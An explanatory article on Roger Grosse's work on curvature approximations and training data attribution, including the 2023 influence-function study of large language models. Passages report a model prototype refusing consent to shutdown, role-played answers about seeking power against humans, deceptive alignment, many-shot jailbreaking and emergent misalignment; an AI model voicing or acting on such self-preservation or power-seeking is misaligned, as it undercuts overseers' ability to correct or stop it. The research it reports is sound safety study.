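# Roger Grosse's research at the University of Toronto and alignment work at Anthropic

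## Grosse's posts, the Toronto group and the ideas behind its research

Roger Grosse is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks learn. He is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them from examples. Much of Grosse's earlier research looked for ways to make training faster and more reliable. He now uses the same mathematics to try to find the training examples responsible when a language model does something surprising. Researchers call this training data attribution. Grosse pursues it as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

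### Career and chairs

Grosse earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science at Stanford. He then completed a doctorate at MIT under Bill Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum, according to his Vector Institute faculty profile, *Roger Grosse*. He came to Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher, joined the faculty, and became a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the city. He also co-created Metacademy, a website that maps which machine learning concepts depend on which others, so that learners can decide what order to study them in.

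Public bodies and foundations pay for much of the research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with government and private backing, appointed Grosse to one of its AI chairs in 2017 and renewed the appointment in 2023. He also received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2021. These dates come from CIFAR's *Roger Grosse*. In 2024 the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences made him a senior fellow of its AI2050 programme. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, the fellowship project concerns algorithms that developers would need for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.

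In the same year, Grosse received a chair at the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, the University of Toronto's centre for research on the social effects of technology. The institute had previously had only one such chair, held by Gillian Hadfield. It created a second and appointed Grosse and his colleague David Duvenaud for five years from 1 July 2024, according to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024).

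Grosse's own university page is a better guide to his posts than some profiles elsewhere, which are out of date or incomplete. The Future of Life Institute still lists him as an assistant professor. The Vector Institute's profile leaves out Anthropic and lists a Canada Research Chair that Grosse does not include among his current posts.

### What the group worked on first

On that page Grosse describes his earlier subject as training dynamics, the way a network's parameters change during training. He wanted to use that understanding to train networks faster and to improve their generalization, or how well they do on examples outside the training set. He also wanted to improve uncertainty estimation (how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy) and the automatic tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as step size that a researcher otherwise picks by hand. The work on speed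 produced K-FAC, a compact approximation of curvature that the later attribution research depends on.

Cem Anil, who completed a doctorate under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton, summarises several of the group's papers on a page at the University of Toronto. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019), by Anil, James Lucas and Grosse, deals with networks that have a guaranteed limit on how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. Such a limit makes it possible to prove, for example, that slightly altering an image cannot change the network's answer. Earlier designs kept to the limit, but the training signal shrank as it passed back through the layers, and the networks lost expressive power. Anil, Lucas and Grosse replaced the usual nonlinear step with one that sorts its inputs. Sorting rearranges values without shrinking them, and the resulting networks were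 provably robust, with little loss of accuracy.

A 2022 paper, *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied generalization to harder problems. Equilibrium models repeat the same computation until the result settles, so researchers can give them more time on a difficult problem. Anil, Grosse and their co-authors found that the extra time helped most when a model settled on the same result wherever it started. Changing training to encourage this property improved performance on hard problems, and penalising it reduced performance.

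Grosse's group worked on safety before his research at Anthropic appeared. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Guodong Zhang, Yuhuai Wu and Grosse trained two networks against each other. A trusted but weaker verifier tries to choose the correct answer, while a stronger, untrusted prover tries to persuade it of a particular answer, whether true or false. On two algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned a rule that extracted reliable information from the prover. The rule held even when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. These tasks were small and well defined, much simpler than judging an argument in ordinary language. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse*, he put the project first among his group's safety directions and called his research style "theory-driven empiricism".

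### Toronto and Anthropic

In December 2023 Grosse was still a visitor at Anthropic. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, he said he had done the research there as a visiting researcher with Anil and Juhan Bae, two of his students who were working at the company (Grosse, 2023). By January 2026 he had a standing post. Goldberg (2026), writing for the university's Faculty of Arts and Science, described him as a member of Anthropic's alignment team "who divides his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley". Grosse now gives his title as member of technical staff on the Alignment Science team and his subject as training data attribution. Duvenaud, by contrast, spent an extended sabbatical on the same team, which he has since completed, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*.

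Students were the main link between Toronto and Anthropic in the 2023 study that made the attribution work widely known. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was published under Anthropic's name. The title page lists Grosse, Bae and Anil as equal core contributors affiliated with Toronto and the Vector Institute; the other fourteen authors have no university beside their names. Grosse said in the talk that the study relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research and on infrastructure that Nelson Elhage built. Anil has since become a research scientist on the Alignment Science team. Grosse and Anil also co-wrote other Anthropic papers, including *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which showed that a prompt containing hundreds of examples of bad behaviour can lead a model to imitate them.

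In the Toronto paper *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested and improved the approximation that the Anthropic study used, but the paper lists only Toronto affiliations for Grosse. They thank Canada's natural sciences research council, the CIFAR chairs programme, the governments of Ontario and Canada, and the companies that sponsor the Vector Institute. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also lists Grosse under Toronto and Vector alone.

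The experiments differ in scale too. The team at Anthropic could study models of up to 52 billion parameters together with the text they were trained on. Wang and colleagues used small image classifiers, two regression datasets and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that anyone can download. Researchers can train small models many times and check directly whether an attribution method predicted the outcome, which is impractical with large ones. So the division probably suits the research, whatever the administrative reasons for it.

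Goldberg does not say how much of his time Grosse spends on each job. Neither the profiles nor the papers show which employer pays for what, who owns the results, or whether Anthropic reviews Toronto papers before they appear. Readers have only bylines and acknowledgements to judge how independent the group's tests are of the company that uses the method. In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Grosse spoke generally about what a university adds, saying that academics can ask more fundamental questions and do research that "might not be directly on a company's critical path" but would help safety efforts at many organisations.

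Grosse also takes on researchers through a third route, MATS, an independent fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors. Fellows do full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS planned its summer 2026 round for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. According to MATS's *Roger Grosse*, his stream works on improving attribution methods and using them to study two puzzles about language models. The first is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that are scattered across its training documents and absent from the prompt. In one experiment that Grosse co-authored, a model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the city as Paris. The second is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly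 in unrelated situations. Attribution suits both puzzles because the behaviour is caused by the training data, but the connection is not obvious.

Grosse's MATS stream calls for knowledge of statistics and applied mathematics, especially numerical linear algebra. Fellows are given prepared projects, or can pursue their own ideas if they are ready to. One version of the stream's description, MATS's *Roger Grosse*, places fellows in Toronto. A second version lists one to two hours of individual meetings a week and a weak preference for Berkeley.

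### Loss, gradient and curvature

The linear algebra comes in because of how networks learn. Training needs a score for each output, and that score is the loss: a number that is large when the network does badly. A language model predicts text piece by piece, and its loss on a passage is high when it gave low probability to the words that actually came next. Write θ for the full list of parameters. With N training examples, the quantity that training tries to reduce is the average loss,

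J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(θ, example 1) + … + L(θ, example N)],

where L(θ, example) is the loss on one example.

The gradient of J gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises this average fastest, and the rate at which it rises. Standard training repeatedly computes the gradient, usually on a small random batch of examples, and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives the slope only at the current parameters, and curvature is how that slope changes as the parameters move.

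A toy case with two parameters, a and b, shows why that matters. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²), which is lowest when both are zero, and training starts at a = 1, b = 1. The slope there is 100 along a and 1 along b. A step of 0.01 times the gradient brings a to zero immediately but lowers b by only one per cent, and b needs about 460 such steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. A larger multiplier would speed up b, but above 0.02, a overshoots zero by more each time and training diverges. Dividing each slope by the curvature in that direction, which is 100 for a and 1 for b, reaches the minimum in a single step. Methods that use curvature in this way are called second-order methods.

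In real losses, the curvature of one parameter depends on the others. The Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, contains all of this curvature information. It has four entries for the toy problem, but for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹. That is far too many to store, let alone to invert, which is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the curvature.

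### Attribution and its place in alignment

Developers train an assistant such as Claude in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it written by people for other purposes. Fine-tuning then turns the model into an assistant by training it on narrower material, including human judgements of which answers are better. Either stage can give the model habits that nobody chose. When asked whether it consented to being shut down, an early prototype of Claude answered that it did not and that it enjoyed living and learning.

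Such an answer could have several explanations. The model might have stitched together passages from its training text, taken on the role of a fictional robot, or drawn on some more general pattern it had learned. Reading more outputs will not show which explanation is right because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, a model could have produced any one output in many ways. At the extreme, a model could be deceptively aligned, giving the answers its users want to hear while lacking the values those answers suggest. Grosse and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2023 but hard to rule out directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network's computation from the smallest parts up. Grosse called that "a very, very ambitious goal" in his 2023 talk and placed attribution between it and reading outputs. In attribution, researchers start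 from a behaviour of interest, find the training examples that contributed to it, and then examine what the model learned from them.

Attribution is defined counterfactually. A training example is influential if the model would have behaved differently without it, or with one more like it. The most direct test is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for every example being tested would be enormously expensive for a large language model. Even small models can require many training runs. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models to obtain reference answers in the GPT-2 experiment.

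Retraining also involves randomness that more money does not remove. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. A change after removing one example may be due to this randomness alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that attribution methods should account for the whole range of models a dataset can yield, rather than treating the outcome as a single fixed model, as older methods do.

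Curvature makes it possible to estimate the effect of an example without retraining. If a new example in the earlier toy loss pulls a and b upward with the same small force, f, the minimum moves by f/100 along a, where the loss is steeply curved, and by f along b, where it is nearly flat. The new example's gradient is the same in both directions, so the hundredfold difference comes from the curvature alone. The calculation that a second-order method uses to choose its step can therefore also estimate what a single example did to the model, provided that someone can carry it out with billions of parameters.

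## How curvature approximations make influence functions computable

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) presents K-FAC, a method designed to give the benefits of curvature with little more computation per update than an ordinary gradient step. An earlier second-order method, Hessian-free optimization, usually needed about 100 updates to train a network adequately, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for methods that rescale each parameter separately. But one Hessian-free update could take hundreds of inner steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

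### From the full matrix to two small ones

Dividing by curvature is safe only where the curvature is positive, because a negative value would reverse the step. A neural network's Hessian also has directions of negative curvature, so K-FAC approximates a substitute, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. G treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss function. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. With standard losses, G has no negative eigenvalues.

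For a language model, G also equals an average of products of gradients. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient as if each sampled output were the correct answer, and averages the products of each pair of gradient entries. G is still as large as the full Hessian, so K-FAC simplifies it in two steps.

The first step drops every entry that links weights in different layers. That leaves one block per layer.

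The second step simplifies each block. Let a be the layer's inputs, or activations, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, before the nonlinear function that follows. The gradient for the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ. For that weight and a second one, from input l to output k, the curvature entry is the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

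average(gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ) ≈ average(aⱼaₗ) × average(gᵢgₖ).

The activation averages form one matrix, A, and the gradient averages form another, S. The block is then approximately A ⊗ S, where ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of A with that entry multiplied by the whole matrix S.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature block has 10¹² entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A and S have a million entries each and take up 8 megabytes together. Inversion also takes less computation, because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width, so inverting A and S takes on the order of 2 × 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁸ for the full block. There is also no need to build the full inverse, because if V is the layer's gradient written as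 a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the curvature-corrected gradient is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

The weak point is the product of averages, which is correct only if the activation products and the gradient products are uncorrelated. Martens and Grosse called this "a major approximation" and did not expect it to be exact in any realistic case, though it reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix in a small digit classifier. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured a relative error of 15–20% while training language models.

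Martens and Grosse credit Tom Heskes with proposing a similar factorization in 2000. They added a way to estimate S with less computation and an automatic adjustment of damping, a constant that keeps steps from becoming too large where the estimated curvature is small. They found both additions crucial in practice.

### The eigenvalue correction

K-FAC restricts the curvatures it can represent, because each eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. In the example layer, 2,000 numbers determine a million curvatures. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) removed this restriction in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. Their method, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one separately, as the average squared gradient in that direction. For the example layer, this requires storing another million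 numbers.

George and colleagues proved that, for the chosen directions, these eigenvalues minimize the total squared error over the matrix entries. By that measure, EK-FAC is never a worse approximation than K-FAC. They also noted that a more accurate matrix does not guarantee a more accurate product of its inverse and a gradient. Optimizers and attribution methods both need that product, so the case for EK-FAC in either use has to come from experiments.

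### K-FAC and its relatives as optimizers

Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. They compared it with a carefully tuned version of gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per update and was much faster in elapsed time, even though each update took more computation. K-FAC also used momentum, and without it was not significantly faster than the baseline. Martens and Grosse ran the experiments on a single computer with a 3-gigabyte graphics card and measured error only on the training set.

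K-FAC did not become the standard way to train large networks. *MAC* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, reports that K-FAC averaged 21.8 seconds per pass through a common image dataset, compared with 8.9 seconds for plain gradient descent. Some quantum physics studies use K-FAC to train neural networks, including *Attention is all you need to solve chiral superconductivity* (2025).

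Related optimizers have come closer to replacing AdamW, the usual choice for language models. AdamW scales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients. Shampoo keeps two small matrices per layer, as K-FAC does, but builds them from the layer's gradient alone. SOAP finds the eigenvectors of Shampoo's matrices and applies Adam, the rule behind AdamW, along those directions. Yu and colleagues describe this as an EK-FAC-style construction. Muon stores neither matrix and evens out the size of each update across directions.

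Researchers disagree about how much these methods help large models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned and compared ten optimizers. They found that the speedup of matrix-based optimizers over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes much of the inconsistency between such comparisons to researchers not adjusting settings properly as models grow.

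In the largest of these tests, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active at a time. Their paper, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, reports that the matrix methods SOAP and Muon consistently did better than AdamW. They also stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), where AdamW deteriorated. In the 2015 experiments, K-FAC likewise gained far more from large batches than gradient descent did. However, SOAP took 2.31 times as long as AdamW for the same number of steps in Yu and colleagues' 760-million-parameter runs. Yu and colleagues report that practitioners often stay with AdamW or choose Muon.

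### The influence function

The computation K-FAC requires is a major drawback in an optimizer but a minor one in attribution. An optimizer has to keep updating its curvature estimate because the parameters change during training. Attribution starts from a trained model, so, as Grosse and colleagues point out, researchers can invert the factors once and reuse them for every query.

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss J. Adding one more example, z, with a small weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The best parameters shift slightly, and the influence of z is the rate at which they shift as ε rises from zero.

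The formula follows from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. For every ε, the new best parameters θ(ε) must satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ denotes the gradient. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J. Therefore

influence of z = dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

Adding one example to a dataset of N corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the predicted change in the parameters is the influence divided by N.

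An average is the simplest case. Take 100 numbers with a mean of 2, and let the loss on a number x be ½(x − θ)², so the best value of θ is the mean. The curvature is 1 everywhere. For a new value of 12, the gradient at θ = 2 is 2 − 12 = −10, so the influence is 10 and the predicted shift is 10/100 = 0.1, which gives a new mean of 2.1. The exact mean is 212/101, or about 2.099. The two differ slightly because the influence function extends the initial rate of change in a straight line, while the true response levels off slightly as the new value's weight grows.

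For a language model, researchers usually care about an output more than about the parameters. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular completion, the influence of z on f is

−∇f(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*),

where ᵀ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and summed. The order of calculation makes a large difference to the cost. Researchers first combine ∇f with the inverse Hessian, once per query, and then compare the result with the gradient of each training example. Without a factored approximation, even that single combination can take thousands of repeated steps, each at least as expensive as a gradient. EK-FAC replaces them with a few matrix multiplications per layer, which is how Grosse and colleagues could apply the method to a 52-billion-parameter model.

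### What the estimate measures in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, where the gradient is zero. But a large neural network usually has many equally good solutions, so some directions have zero curvature and H has no inverse. Developers also often stop training before the gradient reaches zero, to save money or prevent overfitting. Earlier researchers had found that influence estimates agreed poorly with the results of retraining, and some concluded that the method was fragile.

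*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining normally starts from the original initial parameters, while an influence estimate describes a change around the trained ones. The second comes from damping, which holds the parameters near their present values. The third comes from stopping training early, because retraining that continues from the trained model also changes it by training it for longer. The remaining two are errors in the ordinary sense, one from the straight-line approximation and the other from applying the inverse curvature inaccurately.

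Bae and colleagues measured all five parts in models ranging from logistic regression to small language models, deleting a different random training example each time. In the neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. The other two, the true errors, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the result of retraining.

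The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises a modified training objective. For adding an example z with weight ε, the objective is

(1/N) × [D₁(θ, θˢ) + … + D_N(θ, θˢ)] + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished.

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on its existing training data. Each D is a Bregman divergence, which is the change in loss from the old output to the new one, minus the linear approximation of that change at the old output. With the usual losses, minimising this term amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the original labels. The second term is the ordinary loss on the new example. The third penalises distance from the old parameters, and the damping constant λ sets the strength of that penalty.

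When ε is zero, θˢ minimises this objective by construction, however early training stopped. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

influence of z = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ),

where I is the identity matrix, so that λ is added to every eigenvalue of G. A direction with zero curvature now leads to division by λ instead of division by zero, and the inverse always exists. EK-FAC suits this formula well, because it already stores the eigenvalues in a list.

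Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with three reference calculations on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
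| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual figures are noisy because there were only 20 deletions per network, but the last column differs greatly from the others. Agreement on the order of the examples was weaker in some cases, such as LeNet, where the rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.52.

Whether the PBRF is a good substitute for retraining depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that it is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, and that the effect of extra training is only a nuisance in retraining comparisons. But the PBRF does not settle how a model would have turned out if it had been retrained without certain documents. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF and left open how well it captures the training phenomena they cared about. They expected it to miss large reorganisations, such as the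 formation of complex circuits. The reformulation is nevertheless now common. *Steering by Influence* (2026), for example, uses it to weight the data behind activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals.

### Following the training run

Grosse's group also developed a method that stays closer to retraining. In principle, a technique called unrolling can follow an example's effect through every later update. If an update moves the parameters slightly, the next one multiplies that displacement by 1 − ησ along a direction with curvature σ, where η is the step size. Exact unrolling requires saving the parameters at every step. As far as the group knew, the largest model anyone had exactly unrolled by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

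Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, made the calculation cheaper with a method called SOURCE. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. A handful of saved checkpoints is enough to estimate those averages. Adding up the effects over a segment of K steps, SOURCE multiplies the example's gradient along each direction by

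(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ,

where an influence function without damping would use 1/σ. Suppose ηK = 10. In a direction with curvature 1, both factors are almost exactly 1. In a flat direction with curvature 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives about 9.5, because training did not last long enough to move the parameters all the way. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 has nearly the same effect, giving about 9.1. The analysis thus offers a justification for damped influence functions and a way to choose λ, which researchers otherwise tune by hand.

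SOURCE can handle models that have not converged, and it can separate stages of training. Separating stages matters for assistants, which are pretrained and then fine-tuned. An ordinary influence function has to pool both datasets and assume that the final parameters are optimal for all of the data. But with C checkpoints, SOURCE takes C times as much computation as influence functions that use EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in most experiments. They also describe a faster variant whose computation depends on the number of segments, usually three.

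Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by retraining models on random subsets of the data and checking whether each attribution method could rank the outcomes. SOURCE did better than the alternatives when each method used a single trained model. When they averaged scores over ten models, it came first on every task except one image-classification problem. Its advantage was clearest for models stopped after three passes through the data and for models trained on two datasets in turn. Every method did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example. The largest model was a 120-million-parameter GPT-2, so the results do not establish that SOURCE works on a modern assistant.

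In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues examined where methods that follow the training run go wrong. They showed that an efficient form of unrolling, which assumes plain gradient descent, makes large errors when developers train with AdamW, and they derived a corrected version. To check both versions, they repeated each training run exactly, except that they left one example out of one update. For GPT-2 at the highest step size tested, the correction raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28, and from 0.33 to 0.67 at a much smaller step size.

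Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the step size and the number of updates after the example appeared, so estimates were least reliable for data seen early in a long run. Deng and colleagues did not test SOURCE, and their figures do not apply to it directly. SOURCE averages over possible training runs and has an extension for optimizers that rescale the gradient. But it relies on the same straight-line approximation, and pretraining a large language model takes far more updates than any run in either study.

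## What the 2023 study of language models found, and later tests

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to search for the pretraining text that made a language model more likely to give a particular response. They called each prompt and its response a query. A training sequence counted as positively influential if adding another copy of it to the training data would raise the log-probability of the response given the prompt.

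### The procedure

The researchers first fit EK-FAC to the trained model, which takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model. For each query, they then compute the gradient of the log-probability and multiply it by the inverse of the damped curvature, a step called preconditioning. Finally, they compute the loss gradient of every candidate training sequence and take its dot product with the preconditioned query gradient, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The sequence's influence is the negative of this sum.

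Preconditioning takes little compute with EK-FAC, so most of the compute goes to the training gradients. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars in 2023, and a simple search would have to recompute them for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

One way the 2023 study saved a great deal of computation was to score each training sequence by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight, and to compute gradients only for the top 10,000 sequences. This biases the results because the filter discards passages that share the query's theme but almost none of its words, even though the model may have learned from them.

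The other was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. All the query gradients then have to fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues stored each layer's part of the gradient as a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The compression barely changed the influence scores, and with it they could process hundreds of queries in one pass through the data.

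Grosse and his coauthors applied the method to four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately and hold most of a language model's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed.

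### Checking the estimates

Retraining a large model without one sequence was not feasible, so Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the PBRF, which keeps the model close to its trained state. They tested small networks trained on regression and image datasets, and the 810-million-parameter language model on five queries. The comparison also included LiSSA, the usual iterative method, which must start again for each query.

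EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the PBRF about equally well, and EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than a dot product of gradients with no curvature correction. For the language model, the sequences that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the query.

The accuracy check covered models of up to 810 million parameters, so the accuracy of the results for the 52-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation. To save memory, the study also split each of the largest model's curvature factors into two blocks. This further approximation changed the scores only slightly when applied to the 810-million-parameter model.

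### How concentrated the influence was

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of training sequences accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues considered this a crude measure that may understate how concentrated the influence is, because it counts small positive scores that negative ones would largely cancel.

No single training sequence had much influence on a response. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A response of several sentences contains far more information than a score of 1 represents, so the model must have learned to produce it from many sequences together. Scores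 could be higher in the smallest model, where a passage about the band Nickelback scored 2.57 for a spoof answer that mentioned the band.

Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of an ordinary assistant response copied from the training data. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran six queries built from famous passages, and the top sequences always contained the exact text. But the size of a score does not reliably indicate memorisation. The top sequence for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the one for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009.

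### Abstraction and scale

The shutdown query, in which an assistant refuses to consent to being switched off, shows the main effect of scale. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences had little in common with the query except short strings of words. One was a news report about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In his 2023 talk, Grosse said that this passage seemed to involve "some abstract notion of survival instinct".

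Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling hair clips, a top sequence for the smallest model was a legal text about clips on a lift cable, while one for the largest model was a worked arithmetic problem about numbers of friends. The difference was smaller for simple facts, where even the 810-million-parameter model's top sequences often contained the answer.

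Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same sequences on the translated queries. It was close to zero in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

Averaged over 50 queries, influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly through the layers. For individual queries it was more concentrated, mostly in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. Restricting the calculation to the middle layers found the training passages with the most abstract connections to the query. Many earlier studies computed influence only for the final layer to save time, and would probably have missed these passages.

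The printed sequences are not always the highest-ranked ones, so readers should treat the examples with some caution. Grosse and colleagues left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether such sequences were errors or real influences. They paid crowdworkers to read the top sequences for seven queries, and the workers judged most of the sequences relevant.

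### Role-play

In two other queries, the assistant talked like a dangerous AI. In one, it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out. In the other, it said it wanted to gain power and defend itself against humans. For both, the most influential training sequences for the largest model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating, at an abstract level, the behavior of such systems as described in its training data.

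The researchers treated this as only weak evidence against the more worrying possibility that the model was planning towards goals of its own. If planning had produced the answers, one might expect training text about complex plans to rank highly, and none did. But a general ability to plan could come from a very large number of sequences, none of which stands out, and a search for the top sequences would then miss it.

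### The word-order effect

Grosse and colleagues noticed that a training sequence's influence depended on word order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential sequences mentioned the office before the name. The researchers tested this with invented facts that the model could not already know, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Reworded training sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, and what remained was just as large with the words about the presidency deleted, so it came from the name alone and not from the name's connection to the office.

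Translation showed the same effect. For a query that asked for a Mandarin translation of an English passage, a sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. Reversing the order within each pair reduced the influence to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020, so most of what remained after the reversal had nothing to do with translation. Grosse and colleagues report drops of at least a factor of ten across the top sequences, so the drop in this example, about a factor of four, is one of the smaller ones.

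They proposed an explanation based on where a network stores information. The lower layers begin processing words the model has already read, while the upper layers form the detailed prediction of the next word. If "George Washington" comes first in a training sentence, learning from that sentence changes how the lower layers represent the name. But predicting the name later depends on the upper layers, which have separate parameters and do not benefit from the change.

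Influence functions describe only small changes around the trained parameters, so a model might still learn to reverse facts over a full training run. Later in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested this with actual training in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts stated in one order and found that the models could not answer questions that needed the other order. The influence estimates had correctly indicated a weakness in training. But the experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and they do not establish that separate layers are the cause.

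### The limits of the 2023 study

Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus and probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they reported. They also did not test how well the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) approximates real training.

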